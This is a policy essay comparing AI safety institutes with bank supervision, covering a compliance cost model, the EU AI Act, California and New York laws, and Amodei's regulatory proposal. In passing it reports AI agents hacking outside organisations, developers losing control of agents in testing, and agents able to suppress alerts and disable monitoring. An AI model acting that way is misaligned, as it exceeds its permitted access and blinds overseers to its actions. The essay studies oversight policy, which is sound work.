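### The decision rule with an institute's numbers

A firm complies when C < B + p × L, where C is the cost of acting, B is the direct benefit to the firm, and p × L is the expected cost of escalation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an institute advises a developer to delay a release by three weeks and strengthen the model's safeguards. The delay would cost the company $60 million, mostly in lost sales, and bring $35 million in benefits through fewer incidents, free technical help, a better reputation and goodwill among lawmakers.

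If the company ignores the advice, there is a 2 percent chance that another part of the government will step in, which would cost the company $200 million. That makes p × L $4 million and the right-hand side $39 million, so the company launches on time.

In the earlier invented example of a bank's AI inventory, the direct benefit was worth 60 percent of the cost of complying, and the threat of escalation was worth another 75 percent. Here the direct benefit is worth nearly the same share of the cost, about 58 percent. But the threat is worth only about 7 percent, because escalation is much less likely, though it would still hurt the developer.

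The same developer would quickly fix a flaw if the repair cost $500,000 and prevented $3 million in damage. The rule therefore fits the public record of institutes' tests, which shows companies repairing specific weaknesses within days but seldom delaying a release.

The developer would delay the release if the chance of escalation rose above 12.5 percent. It would also delay without any threat if its rivals agreed to wait and its lost sales fell to $30 million. An institute may therefore have more success making one request to all the leading developers than asking each in turn. However, each company would gain by breaking such an agreement, and an institute would have trouble detecting the breach.

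### Does soft oversight fail without backing power?

Sceptics can argue that an institute that can only advise will get documents and minor fixes from developers. Banks mostly ignored the leveraged lending guidance until they expected consequences, and the ECB's climate programme got most of its deeper changes after it set deadlines and threatened penalties. AI developers, who faced no such threat, published safety frameworks but loosened their promises to pause.

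The banking studies cannot show whether guidance works without any threat of enforcement, because every supervisor in them had enforcement powers. They show only what happened when the threat became more credible. Those powers were also not enough by themselves, since Australian firms lacked basic AI controls even though APRA could have penalised them.

Supporters of the institutes can reply that developers have other reasons to cooperate. A company that sells AI to banks and hospitals loses customers if its product leaks their data, so it benefits when skilled testers attack the product for free. It can also cite the test when selling to them. This is a good argument that developers will cooperate in finding security flaws, but a weaker one for dangers that fall mainly on people who are not customers.

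Developers also want to influence future laws. The legislature noted in the opening findings of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, and then made such frameworks compulsory. A company that helps an institute design a test may similarly end up with a legal standard it already meets. This gives leading companies a reason to cooperate early, but also to steer the standard towards what they find easy.

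Like the settings where requests to banks worked, the AI industry has a small number of firms. But those banks also expected to need something from the same authority again. An institute has less to offer developers unless its government controls something they want. Anthropic apparently complied with the White House request about AISI, which suggests that a request can work on a frontier developer if the requester has power over it.

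The claim that non-binding oversight fails without enforcement powers behind it therefore holds for burdensome measures, such as delaying a release, but not for easy ones that also benefit the company.

### Europe's code now has penalties behind it

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Its voluntary code of practice describes one way to do this, and a company that does not sign the code can show in another way that it meets the law. The code therefore resembles supervisory guidance in banking, which is formally optional but shows a firm what the authority will look for.

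*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, but that Meta had not by May 2026. The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send other companies more requests for information. This resembles an exchange of favours, although the Commission announced the terms publicly.

The developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test a model and require a company to reduce a risk. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

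The European Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where they are not sufficient. If a company offers during these talks to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding. This was not possible for the voluntary commitments made at the White House and in Seoul.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, described the approach before August as "very cooperative". In a less reliable account, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, Mills (2026) dates the requests to 1 September and says they went to more than 30 companies.

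In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked into outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents. According to Constantin's summary of the Euronews report in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. If the formal replies contain important facts that the voluntary ones left out, that will be good evidence of what the power to compel answers adds.

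The Commission's powers may not cover the conduct that caused the incidents. Constantin reports that lawyers believe the Act's exemption for research puts testing beyond its scope. The unit using the new powers also had only 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That may be enough to question a few developers closely, but probably not to check many of their answers by running tests. Christoph cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

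### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, took effect in January 2026, and a similar Illinois law starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). California generally gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours.

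New York has gone furthest in applying the banking model to AI. Its law puts the new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Its acting head presented the office as an extension of the department's existing role, according to GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*.

Large developers will have to publish a safety framework, follow it and explain any important change within 30 days. They must also send the office a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Those summaries could reveal dangers that tests before release would miss. Developers will pay the office's costs, the way many banks pay for their own supervision.

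Even so, the office will depend mainly on what companies report. The law's main provisions give it no routine right to examine a developer and no power to halt a dangerous training run. The law also defines reportable incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer could argue that the Hugging Face break-in met neither test.

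The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the example of the delayed release, the company's decision would not change even if it were sure to be fined $1 million. For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, a European fine of 3 percent would be $600 million. A chance of just over 4 percent of receiving that fine would be enough to change the decision, provided that skipping the delay broke the law.

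New York is still hiring staff to enforce the RAISE Act. The state's AI office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November and was still hiring for it (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

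### What California's suit against OpenAI adds

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The suit relies on the state's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so a developer can face legal action even where laws written for AI have gaps.

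California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) also reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office had served the company with a subpoena on 30 September. If the figures are right, investigators learned of about three times as many incidents as the public did. The figures do not show how many incidents an AI safety institute would have learned about by asking.

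OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The fines may matter less than the other remedies. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be only $400,000, although it could count violations in other ways. Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged violations. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, whereas a bank supervisor can act on a weakness before it causes a loss.

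### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei proposed a system closer to bank supervision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). He wants Congress to require risk assessments and outside tests, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block dangerous training. He opposes a general pause, but under his proposal a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

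Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Critics have also called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company wants rules that would protect it from competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already questioned Amodei's role on different grounds in September. He accepted that commercial races make AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubted that the industry should police itself.

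Amodei's stake in the outcome is a reason to examine the plan's details, but it does not prove the plan is bad. Rules could entrench Anthropic if they applied to small competitors that cannot afford large compliance teams. New York reduces this risk by reserving most duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A waiting period might hurt the leading company most, because it would have the strongest model to hold back. But it could also stop a rival from overtaking the leader with a breakthrough, so the effect on competition is hard to predict.

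Capture can also mean that officials go easy on the firms they oversee. State bank examiners seem to have been lenient partly out of concern for the local economy, and a government that sees AI as a source of national strength could be lenient for a similar reason.

Congress may take up the subject soon. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will control both chambers from January but could face resistance from the White House. Mills also describes a Senate bill that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. That is more than twice the daily rate the ECB charged Crédit Agricole, but a developer expecting to lose $60 million from a delay might still prefer to pay the penalty for several months.

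### Which reforms does the banking evidence support?

Evidence from banking gives fairly strong support for placing resident evaluators inside AI companies. Banks took less risk when supervisors gave them more attention and more risk when nearby examiners left. Resident evaluators could also watch training and internal use, which short tests miss. But resident bank examiners can use their legal powers if a manager refuses to answer, while a developer can withdraw access from evaluators who are there only by invitation. A law should therefore guarantee access, and the evaluators' employer should rotate them before they come to see the company's problems as their own.

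Published findings could partly substitute for the confidential ratings that institutes lack. Public criticism of a developer can't cause a run by depositors, so an institute has less reason than a bank supervisor to keep its criticism private. An institute could give a developer time to repair a flaw, then publish what it found and whether the repair worked. It should report on every developer in the same format, so that none could look safer by disclosing less. The main difficulty is that a developer may refuse the next test after a bad report. If access is voluntary, the institute could at least announce the refusal.

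An institute could set deadlines without new powers. The ECB's climate programme suggests that deadlines matter more when firms know what will happen if they miss them. An institute could announce that it will report any serious flaw left unfixed after 30 days to a minister, a parliamentary committee or a regulator that can impose penalties. Similarly, New York's AI office must consider passing incident reports to the attorney general. However, firms would stop taking the threat seriously if the bodies receiving these reports regularly did nothing.

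The case for a power to stop risky training depends more on the cost of stopping than on evidence from banking. Halting a major training run would probably cost a company far more than an institute's goodwill is worth, so a request alone is unlikely to work when competitors carry on. Banking offers a warning about how to use such a power, because the FDIC set no end date when it asked banks to pause crypto services. An order to stop training should state the danger, set a date for review and allow a quick appeal.

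Officials would also need to know about a training run in time to stop it. New York defines frontier models partly by the computing power used to train them, but developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount. A fixed threshold could therefore miss an increasing number of dangerous models. A company might also avoid strict national rules by moving the work abroad or, as the British government fears, by keeping its models out of the country.

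### Would enforcement make companies less candid?

Developers now tell testers some things that no law requires them to disclose. If the same testers could fine them, company lawyers might review every answer, and engineers might stop volunteering awkward details. California's suit gives developers a reason to worry that what they disclose could be used against them. Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's own disclosure that its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

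However, banking gives little reason to think that firms are fully candid without enforcement. Italian banks reported more bad loans after surprise inspections, which suggests that they had been hiding some. The alleged gap between OpenAI's 80 incidents and its 27 public disclosures also suggests incomplete reporting.

The law can discourage concealment by punishing it more heavily than an honest mistake. New York penalises companies that fail to report an incident, but not those that make false statements reasonably and in good faith. It also exempts incident reports from public records requests. The EU sets the same maximum fine, 3 percent of turnover, for withholding information as for breaking the main rules. Hiding evidence of a breach therefore does not lower the maximum fine, but a company might still hide it if it thought the Commission was unlikely to find out.

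Governments could also separate testing from enforcement. An institute could keep ordinary findings to itself and report only serious dangers, unrepaired flaws and deliberate deception to enforcers. Developers would need those conditions in writing before they spoke freely. Some cases would still be unclear, because an engineer who mentions a strange result often does not yet know whether it is serious.
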